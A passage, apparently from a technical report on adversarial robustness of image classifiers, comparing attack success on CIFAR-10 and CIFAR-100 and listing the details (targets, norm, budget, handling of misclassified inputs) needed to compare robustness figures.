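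The number of classes appears to affect how often attacks succeed. The tables include one network design trained by the same method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have images of the same size, and attacked with the same perturbation budget. Among images classified correctly before the attack, attacks succeed on 24% with ten classes and 43% with 100. The extra classes probably account for part of this difference, but CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training images per class.

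One CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 75.28% in Bunzel's paper and 73.10% in the project's tables, even though the goal, norm and budget are the same. The likely reason is that Bunzel uses the result from AutoAttack alone, while the tables give the lowest result from any attack.

A reader can compare robustness figures only if each one comes with the following details:

- The goal, written as a set of acceptable answers, and what counts as success. In the random-target test by Engstrom and colleagues, 0.8% of images ended up in a wrong class that wasn't the target. They count against the network's accuracy but not towards the attacker's success.
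- How the tester chose the targets: at random, by lowest score, or every class in turn, and how many per image. For an avoided set, this means the full list of classes and the reason for it.
- The norm, with the budget or the distance measured under it, and the attack with its number of steps and starting points.
- The number of classes. If many are alike, the tester should also give the share of errors that stay among similar classes.
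- What happens to inputs that the classifier gets wrong before the attack. A tester can leave them out, count them as failures or enter them as distances of zero, and should report accuracy on unaltered images so that readers can convert between success rates and robust accuracy.
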